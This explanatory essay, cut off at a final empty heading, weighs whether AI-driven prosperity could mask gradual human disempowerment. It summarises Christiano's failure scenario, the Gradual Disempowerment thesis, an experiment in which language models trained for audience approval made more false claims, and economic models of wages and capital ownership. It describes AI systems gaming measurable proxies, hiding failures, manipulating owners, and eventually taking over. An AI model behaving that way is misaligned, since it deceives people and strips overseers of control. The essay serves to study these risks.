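# Is AI-driven economic growth good or bad if people may be losing control? The arguments on each side

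## Where the question comes from

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of people's influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems take over their roles in each. Companies and governments hand work to software because it does the work better or more cheaply, and at some point the people nominally in charge can no longer change the course of events, even though nobody has seized power. Researchers who study the risks of AI mostly regard this as a disaster. Yet it could happen during an economic boom, with incomes rising and most public statistics improving, and people living through it might reasonably ask whether anything had gone wrong.

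The question in this form goes back to *What failure looks like*, an essay that Paul Christiano (2019) posted on the online forum LessWrong in March 2019. He tried to replace the familiar picture of AI catastrophe, in which a malicious machine takes its makers by surprise, with one he found more realistic. By the time Filan (2021) interviewed him, Christiano had led a team at OpenAI working on the alignment of language models and had moved to the Alignment Research Center, where he looked for ways to make future AI systems serve human interests.

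The essay has two parts. In the first, machine learning makes society much better at reaching goals that are easy to measure, such as persuading a voter, than goals that are hard to measure, such as helping the voter work out whom to support, and people gradually lose control. In the second, AI systems that seek influence for themselves behave well until a crisis and then stop. The passage about prosperity comes near the end of the first part.

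### What Christiano predicted

In Christiano's account, many members of the public have a vague sense that something is off, and they back populist reforms that are mostly misdirected. A few states slow down and fall behind their rivals economically and militarily. He expects "genuine ambiguity and uncertainty" among "intellectual elites" about whether the state of affairs is good or bad. He gives separate reasons for their disagreement, none of which is ignorance or bribery.

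One is that "people really will be getting richer for a while". Economic growth is a rise in the value of what an economy produces; welfare is how well people's lives go. The two usually rise together, but not always. If a street buys alarms and better locks after a run of burglaries, output goes up, but nobody on the street is better off than before the burglaries. Christiano is talking about people's own wealth, which is closer to welfare than output is. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, takes him to mean that people will for a time be better off in absolute terms than they are today.

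But just before this, Christiano lists "appear to be prosperous" among the goals the system is optimising for, and earlier in the essay he contrasts wealth on paper with effective control over resources. So his story seems to start with real gains, but the evidence of later gains becomes less and less trustworthy as the measures stop tracking what they are meant to measure. He gives no date for this change and doubts that people living through it would agree on one.

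He also claims that, in the short term, the forces taking control from people will look much like corporate lobbying against the public interest or ordinary principal-agent problems. In a principal-agent problem, a principal delegates a task to an agent who may have other interests. For example, a mechanic who knows which part of a car is worn can sell the owner a repair she doesn't need, because she can't tell the difference. Voters are in roughly the same position with a legislator whom an industry is courting. Societies have long lived with such problems, and an observer who saw AI-run companies capturing their regulators might well see it as more of the same.

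Whether the likeness is reassuring depends on what happens after the short term. In a comment on the essay, Tobias Baumann asked why AI should make matters worse, since organisations already chase what they can measure and societies usually limit the damage. Christiano answered that machine learning mostly consists of trying many things and doing more of what works, which favours measurable goals, though he agreed that this is not necessarily true of every possible kind of AI. The economist Robin Hanson goes further and argues that what economists know about principals and agents does not support the fear.

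Christiano also expects "legitimate arguments" about whether the "implicit long-term purposes" of AI systems are really so much worse than those of public companies' shareholders or corrupt officials. Implicit purposes are the ends the systems in fact promote, whether or not anyone chose them. The comparison sets a low standard, since he does not compare AI systems with a wise and honest government. Calling the arguments legitimate means that they deserve an answer, but they could still be wrong.

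### A forecast inside a story of failure

Christiano wrote the passage as part of an account of what happens "if we fail to solve intent alignment", so it is not a balanced verdict on AI-driven growth. An AI system is aligned in this sense when it tries to do what the people it works for want. Suppose a hotel puts software in charge of guests' complaints. An aligned system gets the broken shower mended. An unaligned one makes the complaint form hard to find, not out of ill will towards the guests but because its goal is a low number of complaints, which is different from the manager's goal.

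Christiano hoped this failure would not happen and, on balance, expected that it would not. In the discussion that followed, he said his median outcome was that people solve the alignment problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. His prediction about divided elites therefore applies only if the failure occurs. He attached no probability to the split and offered no survey or other data on what educated people believe.

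He also does not conclude that the outcome is acceptable. The first part of the essay ends with people losing any real ability to influence where their society is going, and present human values surviving as one force among many, "not even a particularly strong one".

The comfortable period may not last long, either. Carl Shulman, another researcher, complained in the comments that the essay gave readers too mild a picture of the end state, in which AI systems would hold the means of force. Christiano agreed that there had been a miscommunication. He expected a takeover to follow the first part of the story fairly soon, perhaps after about a year, and said the whole stage could look very brief to an onlooker. He had focused on it because it included the last moments when people could still have changed the result. Shulman doubted that the intermediate state was stable, because people with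 fairly well-aligned AI would use it to fix the rest, and people who had lost the power to do so would go on to lose nearly everything. If either man is right about the timing, elites would have little time to settle their disagreement.

Clarke, who spent about seventy hours trying to pin down the first part of the essay, sees the ambiguity as one cause of the failure. People find it harder to act together on a shared problem when they disagree about how serious it is. He compares this to the long dispute over whether capitalism is good or bad in the long run. In his account, scholarly debate about whether things are going well helps make the situation permanent.

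Clarke also found that readers disagreed about how bad the resulting world would be, and he set out four possibilities. Humans might slowly die out, as insects do in a world that people run for their own ends. They might stay healthy but lack freedom or understanding, absorbed in addictive virtual realities. They might enjoy a better world than today's, but with human values remaining only one influence among several and humanity getting just 1% of the resources in space it could otherwise have reached. Or the measurable goals might, after repeated correction, come to reflect much of what people care about. He thought Christiano had something like the third in mind, though he could not see why it would be the most likely.

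On that reading, part of the disagreement comes from what people compare the third world with. It is better than the present but far worse than what humanity might have had, so two people could accept every fact about it and still disagree about whether it is good.

### From a scenario to a named thesis

Six years later a related worry acquired a name and a systematic argument. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper by six researchers, cite Christiano's essay but drop its main condition. In his story things go wrong because people fail to build AI systems that try to do what they want. Kulveit and colleagues argue that success at this would not be enough. Each system could do exactly what its user asked while the economy, culture and the state, taken as wholes, drifted away from serving people. Their case rests on six claims:

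1. Large social systems such as governments and economies now broadly produce what people want, but nothing in their nature guarantees it.
2. Two things keep them that way. People steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems need human work and thought in order to function at all. The second of these is implicit alignment, and it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.
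3. As the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken and the results can drift.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will follow those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another. A company can turn economic power into favourable laws, and the laws into more economic power.
6. If several systems drift together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive.

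The sixth claim covers a wide range of outcomes, which Kulveit and colleagues divide into two kinds. In relative disempowerment, people stay as rich as before or grow richer, but their share of influence shrinks. For example, a family that owns all of a bakery worth £100,000 decides what goes in the window. If investors turn the bakery into a chain worth £10 million and leave the family with 5%, the family's stake grows fivefold to £500,000, but the family no longer makes the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot secure even basic needs or freedoms. A comparable case is a cleaner in a boom town whose wages stay the same while incoming firms bid up rents until she cannot afford a room. The paper describes AI systems similarly outbidding people for land, energy and raw materials.

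The relative form is the closer match to Christiano's passage. Kulveit and colleagues expect it to come with strong growth and apparent prosperity that could hide the shift of power. They imagine a state with lower crime, less petty corruption and efficient services, but with elections that decide very little. They regard even a comfortable version as a great loss, because people could no longer direct resources towards goals they chose. They are less sure about culture. They concede that a world in which AI systems make most of the films, news and teaching materials is "not obviously bad in and of itself", though it would leave people less able to resist harmful ideas.

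*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* presented a version of the argument in July 2025 at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences. It is a position paper, which means it argues for a view, and it draws on history, economics and political science. Neither it nor the longer paper measures disempowerment, though the longer paper lists ways of measuring it as future work. The thesis is much more explicit than Christiano's sketch, but it is still a forecast.

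Other researchers have since drawn on and criticized the disempowerment thesis of Kulveit and colleagues. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques the mechanisms proposed in two gradual scenarios, including theirs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) connects the thesis with everyday chatbot use, but treats the disempowerment they describe as more permanent and more structural than anything that happens in a single conversation.

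### Two questions

Two different disagreements run through all this.

The first is whether prosperity shows that people are still in control. At present it is fairly good evidence. Kulveit and colleagues point out that consumer spending makes up around 70% of US output and that around 60% of output goes to pay for work, so the economy consists largely of people producing things for other people. Consumers have money to spend mainly because someone needs their labour. If their income came from somewhere else, such as shares or a state payment, prosperity would be weaker evidence of control. An heir, for example, may receive a generous allowance from a family trust and have no say in what the trustees do.

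According to *Who's in Charge?*, deferring to an AI system is neither a problem in itself nor proof that someone has lost power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows that people could remain numerous and prosperous while permanently losing their influence. Its test for permanent disempowerment is stricter than delegation, requiring that people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Someone who leaves her savings to an adviser is still in control even if she never looks at the accounts, because she can dismiss the adviser, whereas an heir cannot dismiss the trustees of her inheritance. It also matters who "people" are, since a handful of owners might keep firm control of AI systems while everyone else loses it.

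The second question is whether AI systems, if they do gain control, would pursue worse ends than powerful people pursue now. Growth figures don't help answer it, because the answer depends partly on what ends the systems would actually promote and partly on what is worth wanting. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* traces much of the pessimism to the stock image of a machine that turns the universe into paperclips, which may be a poor guide to the systems companies really build. Someone could believe that people are losing control and still find the result tolerable, because shareholders and officials were never pursuing the common good either. Someone else could agree about the shareholders and officials but still object, because people can sometimes vote out an official or break up a company.

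## How growing wealth could hide a loss of control

The pessimists argue that AI could break the link between prosperity and control, so that prosperity continues, at least for some years, even as people lose control. Christiano focuses on the goals that AI systems are good at reaching. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons why economies have served people so far and why they might stop.

### Goals that are easy to measure

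Trial and error works when someone can measure the results. A shop can try two window displays, count the customers who come in and keep the better one. It can't use this method to learn which goods its customers will still be glad they bought in five years, because the answer comes too late and doesn't show up in sales figures. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano argues that machine learning, which tries out strategies in huge numbers, will widen the gap between our ability to pursue goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. In his examples, AI helps much more with reducing reported crimes than with preventing crime, and much more with raising people's reported satisfaction than with helping them live well.

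People can still get some use from such systems by choosing a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they really want. Profit can stand in for value to customers, and the number of complaints for the quality of policing. A proxy works well enough while the easiest way to improve the number is to do the job. A police force that has never tried hard to cut complaints can do so by catching more burglars. After that, making it difficult to complain may be easier than catching still more, and a powerful enough search will find that option along with many others that nobody thought to forbid. Christiano expects automated law enforcement to hide its failures and create a false sense of security. He expects companies to make their profits mostly through consumer manipulation, regulatory capture, extortion and theft.

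In his account, people respond to the trouble for a while by choosing better measures and banning the worst abuses. But the system grows too complex for people to work out the repairs themselves, so they hand that job to AI systems too, which also have to be scored. If a city scored its automated auditor on the number of faults it reported, it would get many reports, but perhaps not of the faults that mattered. Eventually, large reforms fail because millions of systems pursuing simple goals work against them.

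Apparent prosperity is one of the easily measured goals. Governments and managers are already judged on growth figures, so anyone who builds AI systems for them has a reason to train the systems to raise those figures. The figures could then keep improving whether or not people's lives did. Voters who used them to check how things were going would be relying on numbers that the systems had learned to raise.

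Personal wealth can also stop giving its owner control over resources. In Christiano's story, investors own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the profits to change the world, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking that they have had an impact. Suppose a shareholder pays to clean up a river. She receives water tests, photographs and grateful letters, but the river stays just as dirty. She could send someone to look, but if that person also relies on AI systems trained to keep clients happy, she may be no better informed. Two years later, Filan asked Christiano what losing control would look like. Christiano described someone with a fortune on paper whose instructions somehow have no effect, and who can't find out what is really happening or whom to hold responsible.

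This is a forecast, and Christiano doesn't estimate how fast proxies fail. Profit has always been an imperfect measure of value, but it has stayed usable because customers compare products, rivals expose bad ones and courts punish fraud. His argument depends on AI systems finding ways around such checks faster than people can fix them. Nobody has tested that for a whole economy, but an experiment has tested the narrower question of whether a language model that learns to win customers also learns to mislead them.

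### Models trained to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had language models compete for sales, votes and attention. They used two small open-weight models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family. The models wrote sales pitches from real Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of US congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles.

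For each item, a model wrote two versions. Another language model simulated twenty people with different life stories, who each commented on both versions and picked one. El and Zou then trained the first model on the version that most of the simulated people preferred. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the comments. They used 1,024 items per task for training and another 1,024 for testing, and they instructed the models to stay truthful.

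The audience's choice is the proxy here. A decent seller or campaigner wants a text that is both appealing and true, but the training rewarded only the appeal. To check the texts' accuracy, El and Zou had another language model compare each one with its source. The results for text feedback were as follows.

| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | Texts with false claims before training | Texts with false claims after training |
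|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The share of campaign statements with populist language also rose, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. The share of posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour rose from 1.6% to 1.9% for Qwen and from 1.0% to 1.4% for Llama. El and Zou found an increase in nine of the ten combinations of model and behaviour. In one case, the listing for a watch cover didn't specify the material. The untrained model didn't mention one either, but the model trained with text feedback told customers that the cover was soft, flexible silicone.

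Nobody rewarded the models for lying, so this is the sort of side effect that Christiano's argument predicts. But the evidence is uneven. The near-tripling of false claims in Qwen's social media posts held up each time El and Zou repeated the check. Llama's sales pitches are weaker evidence, because in two of the three repetitions the checker found exactly the same rate of misrepresentation before and after training. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but won hardly any more customers, so the false claims don't seem to have helped much. Llama's social media posts won more attention while becoming more accurate.

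The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods, so the pattern is less tidy than the abstract makes it look. The sales gain is also a margin in head-to-head contests in which nobody bought anything.

The other weakness is that the audiences were simulated. El and Zou asked real people to compare product descriptions by the trained and untrained Llama models, and people preferred the trained model's text in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%, close to the figure from the simulation. So the gain in persuasiveness carried over to real people, at least for one model and one task. It is less clear whether the dishonesty would persist with real audiences. El and Zou acknowledge that real customers can look things up and punish a seller who invents facts. When they replaced the simulated audience's life stories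 with profiles giving only age, sex, education and income, misrepresentation in sales and populism still rose on average, but election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

El and Zou answer part of this. If people come to leave their shopping to AI assistants, sellers will really be addressing language models, and training against a simulated buyer will be realistic preparation for the market. The experiment may then be a better guide to the future than to the present. It would still concern the honesty of individual messages, which is very different from control of an economy.

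### What ties production to people

Dishonest sales pitches do limited damage while sellers need buyers and buyers have wages to spend. Kulveit and colleagues ask what happens when those conditions no longer hold.

They use a cup of coffee to explain why economies serve people fairly well without any built-in concern for them. Farmers, agricultural scientists, hauliers and baristas all help get the cup to the customer, though most of them are thinking of their own pay. The customer can afford it because somebody needs her work. Production is therefore tied to human wants through both what consumers buy and what workers earn. In the United States, the labour share, the part of national income that pays for work, has hardly changed for over a century.

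Both ties depend on employers needing people. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, so people could move into more complex work. Kulveit and colleagues think that AI may take over the complex work too, leaving displaced workers with no better work to move into. Their pay falls and, without redistribution on an unprecedented scale, so does their power as customers to decide what gets made. Meanwhile, businesses leave more of their hiring, investment and choice of suppliers to AI systems, which removes human judgement from producers' decisions too.

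This could happen even if no one wants it. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to a firm that doesn't. Training an expert takes years, but a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. Firms that employ people must also follow minimum wage and safety rules and pay social security contributions. Kulveit and colleagues saw few comparable costs for AI when they wrote. Students who expect machines to do a job soon also have little reason to train for it, and when fewer people train, employers have another reason to automate.

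People would also lose ways to steer the economy deliberately. Strikes work because employers can't easily replace the strikers, and boycotts work because the people taking part make up a good part of the market. Refusing on principle to work for a harmful industry puts pressure on it only if the industry can't get an AI system to do the job.

### A rising income and a falling share

None of this has to make people poorer at first. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, income from shares, state payments or a universal basic income paid to everyone whether or not they work could more than make up for lost wages.

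People's income can grow while their influence over the economy shrinks. In a hypothetical economy, total spending starts at 100, of which people direct 90 and AI systems direct 10. If the total grows by 15% a year after inflation and the part people direct grows by 5%, people direct more spending each year but a smaller share of the total.

| Year | Total spending | Spending that people direct | People's share |
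|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| 5 | 201 | 115 | 57% |
| 10 | 405 | 147 | 36% |
| 20 | 1,637 | 239 | 15% |

After twenty years, people spend about 239, or about 2.7 times as much as at the start, but their share of total spending has fallen from 90% to about 15%. Their share drops below half in the seventh year, when their spending is already up by more than a third. A household that looked only at its own budget would see its spending rise throughout the twenty years.

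The share of spending that people direct after *t* years is 0.9 × (1.05/1.15)^*t*, so how fast it falls depends on the gap between the two growth rates. If the total grew by 6% a year instead of 15%, people would still direct about 74% of spending at the end. The example shows that people's incomes can rise while they lose much of their influence, but it gives no reason to expect a gap as wide as ten points.

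Ordinary statistics would barely show the shift. Output figures count spending regardless of who directs it, so a data centre that serves a purpose nobody chose counts for as much as a hospital that costs the same. Growth would still look excellent in an extreme case that Kulveit and colleagues imagine, where nearly all economic activity goes into AI operations, including calculations that no human understands, for ends that don't matter to people. They suggest recording AI's share of output separately from labour's and capital's.

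Even with that category, some cases would be hard to classify. If people owned the companies that spend the other 1,398, an accountant would credit the whole economy to people. Whether they controlled it would depend on whether the owners' wishes made any difference to what the companies did, and Christiano's investors would probably be wrong about that.

On the same figures, relative disempowerment could become absolute. If a fixed fraction of all spending goes on land and the amount of land never changes, the price of land rises as fast as total spending, roughly sixteenfold in twenty years. People's budgets grow only 2.7-fold in that time, so if they spend the same fraction on land as before, they get about a sixth as much. They might have far more of whatever factories and computers can produce and still struggle to pay for food and housing, which need land.

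Kulveit and colleagues add that thinking might be cheap and virtual entertainment abundant in such a world. Producers might also stop making resource-intensive goods for people once other customers paid better, and let the supply chains for those goods decay. People who owned land would gain from the same rise in prices, so how people fare would depend a good deal on what they own.

### Wages that rise before they fall

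The invented figures don't show whether any plausible economic process would produce such a pattern. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models the labour market as AI approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the paper defines as AI able to perform every task that humans can. In some versions of the model, wages rise and then collapse, and Kulveit and colleagues based a chart on one of these versions.

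The model divides human work into very small tasks that differ in complexity. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises exponentially, as computing power has. Production requires all the tasks, and extra effort on one only partly makes up for a shortage of another.

Imagine ten such tasks, machines that can do 40 units of work and workers who can do 10. When machines are able to do six of the tasks, each of the six gets about 6.7 units of machine work, while each of the other four gets 2.5 units of human work. The human tasks hold everything up, so employers compete for workers and pay them well. When machines can do eight of the tasks, every task gets 5 units. Workers have stopped being the bottleneck, and no employer will pay a person more than the cost of a machine that does the same work. In general, labour keeps its scarcity value as long as

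K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ)

where K is capital, meaning machines, computers and buildings, L is labour, and Φ is the fraction of tasks that machines can do.

Before that point, wages rise and then fall. Automation raises wages by making the economy more productive, but it also lowers them by crowding workers into fewer tasks. If the tasks in the ten-task example depend on one another as strongly as in Korinek and Suh's main simulations, the wage is about 2.6 times its final level when machines can do five or six tasks, 2.0 times at seven and 1.0 times at eight. Korinek and Suh also give a sharper case, with ten times as much capital as labour and tasks that depend on one another more strongly. In that case, the total wage bill climbs until machines can do a little over 80% of tasks and then drops by about 85%, which workers who judged their prospects by recent pay rises would not have expected.

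Saving can delay or prevent the fall in wages. Automation makes capital more profitable, so people build more of it, and a larger stock of machines makes workers scarce again. Wages therefore depend on how fast capital accumulates relative to automation. Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios. They took the dates for two of them from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who guessed in 2023 that AGI might arrive in 5 to 20 years.

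| Scenario | Assumption about tasks | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The fraction left to people shrinks by 1% a year and never reaches zero | They keep rising, roughly in line with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do every task after 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do every task after 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
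| Bout of automation | Machines take over a large fraction quickly, but a long tail of tasks remains | They collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, the economy booms after wages have collapsed, with output eventually growing by 18% a year. Their starting values imply that a collapse cuts the initial wage by nearly two-thirds.

The scenarios differ mainly because of what they assume about whether the complexity of human work has an upper limit. If it does, machines eventually pass that limit and wages collapse, however much people save. Korinek and Suh defend the idea of a limit by pointing out that the human brain has finite computing capacity. If there is no limit, and enough hard tasks always remain, wages can rise for ever. With the values in their simulations, this happens as long as the fraction of tasks left to people shrinks by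 less than 18% a year, far more than the 1% in the business-as-usual case. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which presents the same scenarios in plainer terms, notes that wages may also fall if automation goes too fast, even if it never becomes complete.

Workers do better in some extensions of the model. A society may reserve certain jobs for people even though machines could do them; Korinek and Suh mention priests and judges. If there were enough of these jobs, labour would stay scarce and wages would keep growing. Slowing automation also helps workers in an AGI scenario, but a growing amount of output is lost. If AI speeds up research, it raises all incomes, including wages.

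Other extensions are bleaker. When workers differ in skill, a shrinking group of stars may earn more and more while automation devalues the work of the majority, so even a rising average wage could mislead. And when Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, which takes 10% of income, wages in the business-as-usual case peak after about ten years and labour loses its scarcity value after 25. This supports the worry about land and energy, but it fits the masking argument less well, because the shortage eventually stops growth too, which would alert people to the problem.

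Korinek and Suh's model has a single representative household that does all the work and owns all the capital. This is the most important simplification for the wider argument. When the household's wages collapse, its income from capital rises so much that it ends up far richer. The results therefore concern the price of labour. They support the claim that rising wages today don't guarantee rising wages later, and that pay can collapse during a boom. They can't show that people become poor, which depends on how many of them own capital, or that anyone loses control of capital.

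### A smaller share of a much larger total

Many people who read the worked example would take the 239, because it buys more than the 90 they started with and a share of a total doesn't feed or house anyone. When a country's neighbours grow faster than it does, its share of the world economy shrinks, but its citizens may be no worse off. An ordinary person also already has almost no say in where humanity is going. If humanity's share of control fell from 90% to 15%, she might never notice, but she would notice better medicine and a shorter working week.

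In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Robin Hanson treats the growth of AI wealth as a familiar worry. He accepts that paid AI systems could save their earnings, accumulate capital and eventually control most of the world's capital, but he distinguishes this from what Christiano fears.

In a reply quoted in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Christiano concedes that without conflict, people are worse off only relative to AI or to other people who can make good use of it, and that AI probably still makes them richer in absolute terms. He still considers this a problem because "we care about our fraction of influence over the future" as well as our short-term wealth.

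That answer doesn't have to come from envy of machines. Some decisions, such as whether to turn a valley into a reservoir or give AI systems legal rights, can go only one way, so a larger economy can't give both sides what they want. The side with 15% of the influence will usually lose, however well its members live. Each person has very little influence alone, but people need many of the same things, such as breathable air and land to grow food on, so at present they often push in the same direction without having to organise. If most of the spending came from systems that needed none of these things, that shared pressure would count for much less.

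Influence also protects wealth. Christiano sets conflict aside when he says that people lose only in relative terms, but a small share would be most dangerous in a conflict. The 239 is worth having as long as those who direct the other 1,398 leave it alone and don't bid up the price of everything people need. Someone who is confident of that, and who mainly wants a comfortable life for herself and her children, has little reason to mind the falling share. But if she also wants people to keep deciding what kind of society they live in, she has lost something important even if the money is safe.

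## The case that people can grow rich and stay protected

Optimists expect fast growth to bring people alive today far more income and much better medicine, though many accept that humanity's share of the economy would shrink. They think people could keep the gains through ownership, taxes and the law, even if nobody needed their work. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics and ethics of AI, has argued for most of this in essays and online debates.

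### What a delay would cost

Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* illustrates the gains that optimists have in mind. If AI workers speed up progress as much as a second Industrial Revolution would, people in 2100 will see the people of 2025 as poor, sickly and short-lived, much as people in 1975 saw those of 1800.

Barnett worries about people who would die before the gains arrived. He reasons that AI systems advanced enough to threaten humanity would almost certainly be able to transform medicine too, and might cure ageing. If developers delay AI for years or decades to make it safer, many people alive today will die of things it could have prevented. He concludes that people now alive should want AI sooner, unless they are unusually averse to risk or think it very likely that AI will kill everyone. He thinks an extinction risk above 50% would justify delay, but one below 15%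 would not.

Advocates of delay usually argue that future generations could be so numerous that even a tiny cut in the risk of extinction outweighs any loss to people alive today. Barnett replies that this reasoning applies better to an asteroid than to AI, because an asteroid could end civilisation altogether, while AI systems that replaced people could carry on a civilisation of their own. His reply works only if that civilisation would be worth roughly as much as a human one, which his critics don't accept.

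Even if only people now alive count, the argument depends on how much safety a delay would buy, which Barnett's percentages leave out. Suppose that 0.8% of people die each year, roughly the present world rate, and that everyone who lives to see advanced AI arrive safely gets the medical benefits. A ten-year delay then costs about 8% of people their chance. If the risk of extinction is *p* without the delay and *q* with it, the delay improves an average person's chance of reaching the benefits when

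0.992^10 × (1 − q) > 1 − p

If the risk starts at 15%, a ten-year delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk to below about 8%. If the risk starts at 50%, a cut to 45% is enough. If it starts at 5%, no ten-year delay is worthwhile, even one that removes the risk completely. The case for delay is somewhat stronger if we also count the ordinary years of life that people would lose to extinction. So two people who agree about the medicine can still disagree about the pace, because one thinks AI is more dangerous or expects more from ten years of safety work.

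This sum leaves out a peaceful loss of control, since nobody dies of it. Someone who wants people to go on deciding what kind of society they live in would have to add it as a separate harm. The sum also assumes that people can't get the medicine without losing control. They might be able to use AI for medical research while delaying the handover of companies and ministries, although competition between firms and between states would make that harder. And a cure for ageing helps only those who can get it, which depends on what people without jobs would live on.

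### Living without being needed

Barnett answers that many people already live well without working, such as retirees who live on savings, investments and public support. He argues that people in an AI economy could similarly own land, businesses and shares, and trade them or the income from them for what AI systems produce.

Barnett also points out that every person is already much weaker than the rest of humanity combined. If everyone else decided to rob or kill one woman, she couldn't stop them, but she doesn't spend her life worrying about it because the legal system she belongs to protects her. He thinks the law could also protect people from AI systems that are collectively much stronger than they are.

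Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* quotes the blog No Set Gauge on how this might turn out. The world would resemble a much richer, more unequal and more static Norway, where the proceeds of AI, like those of oil, reach everyone. Everyone would live well, though some would be far richer than others. Even in this best case, people without a lot of capital would have no chance of affecting the wider world, and their ambitions would be limited to their own social circles.

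The retirees show that people can live well without working, but they are weaker evidence that people would be safe if nobody worked. The workers who pay for today's pensions expect to grow old, many have parents who draw a pension, and pensioners vote. AI systems would have none of the workers' reasons to support people who don't work. A retiree who loses her savings may also be able to go back to work, or her children may support her from their wages. If nobody could earn a wage, a family that lost its capital would have nothing to fall back on.

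One of Barnett's critics asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept people out of their habitat. Barnett would say that AI systems, unlike the first people to reach the chimpanzees' forest, will start out inside a working legal order. The owners' position depends on a separate question, whether AI systems would have reasons to stay inside that order once they no longer needed people.

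### Would owners keep their share?

AI makes ownership more valuable in one respect. Christiano points out in *Machine intelligence and capital* that people can usually own and control the machines, land and ideas they produce, but they can't own other people. A firm that pays to train an engineer loses the investment when she leaves for a competitor, but it can keep an AI system it trains. If most of the value in the economy lay in things that people can own, investors might keep more of what their investments produced than they do now.

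Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that this would be enough. He expects humanity's share of capital to shrink even if it starts out owning all of it and there is no violence at any stage. He compares humanity to the landed aristocracy, which held nearly all the capital and controlled politics before the Industrial Revolution. Industrialisation needed enormous investments in canals, railways and mills, which might have strengthened the landowners, but within 100 to 200 years they had become at best a minor force.

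Beren argues that the kind of capital that mattered changed. Land gave a modest, predictable return, while factories earned much more and could expand. Many industrialists began with a small loan for a single mill or mine and then reinvested the profits, so they didn't need the landowners' money for long. The landowners also couldn't simply raise rents to capture the extra profit, because they knew exactly what a field would yield to a farmer but had little idea what it was worth to someone who wanted to build a steelworks on it.

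An index fund holds shares in every company on a list, in proportion to each company's size. Beren argues that buying one may not save a modern investor from the landowners' mistake, because the lists consist of established companies and most of the growth in an economic revolution goes to new ones. No fund today holds a stake in every start-up, even in Silicon Valley alone. Jan Kulveit makes the same argument in doubting that index funds would give people a stake in the whole AI economy. Defenders of ownership have answered that people could instead have AI systems look for investments for them, much as venture capital funds do for their clients now.

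Small losses add up. If existing owners lose a fraction *x* of their share of the economy to newcomers in each round of investment, they have (1 − *x*)^*n* of that share left after *n* rounds. They lose half of it in about 69 rounds at 1% a round, and more than 99% in seven rounds at 50%. Beren thinks existing owners today probably capture less than half of new value, and that faster growth shortens the rounds. He agrees that their wealth might still grow rapidly, so this is another route to relative disempowerment.

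But the historical newcomers were people. When a mill owner overtook a duke, humanity's share of the economy stayed at 100%. Beren acknowledges that his conclusion depends on AI systems that can own the wealth the old owners lose and reinvest it for themselves. His remedy is to prevent the emergence of AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves. Without such systems, the aristocracy's decline mainly suggests that today's rich could be overtaken by other people.

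A comment on Beren's LessWrong essay goes further, arguing that even self-supporting AI systems needn't take much if other AI systems faithfully serve their owners. The comment compares this to an industrial revolution in which aristocrats with, say, 80% of the capital also had the devoted service of 80% of the industrialists and workers. The aristocrats would know about every promising steelworks because their own engineers had designed it. This answers the objection about information if alignment succeeds and the loyal systems are as capable as the independent ones.

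The history of aristocracies offers evidence for both sides. Another commenter pointed out that the heirs of European nobility are still very rich on average. Someone replied with the counterexamples of the French royal family, the Qing dynasty and the Native American chiefs, adding that people notice the dynasties that survived. Beren concedes that many descendants of aristocrats live better than their ancestors did, with modern medicine and easy travel. Barnett notes that some aristocrats became industrialists, and he borrowed the comparison for *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* to illustrate how power might pass to AI systems peacefully and without disaster. None of these examples shows what happened to a typical landowning family, which would be a better guide to what a typical person could expect.

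Owners might also lose control of their wealth while still legally owning it. Beren argues that investors already find it hard to control managers, who know the business and have more at stake in it, and would find it harder still if the managers were AI systems that thought faster and knew more. Kulveit's example is the British tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from bodies that have collected customs since the thirteenth century. The king once had much influence over what they collected and could spend the money, but he has since lost both powers. One critic objected that English kings didn't lose these powers quietly and gradually, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. If the critic is right, control over money is harder to take from its owners than Kulveit suggests, and people would probably notice the attempt.

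### Who has capital to begin with

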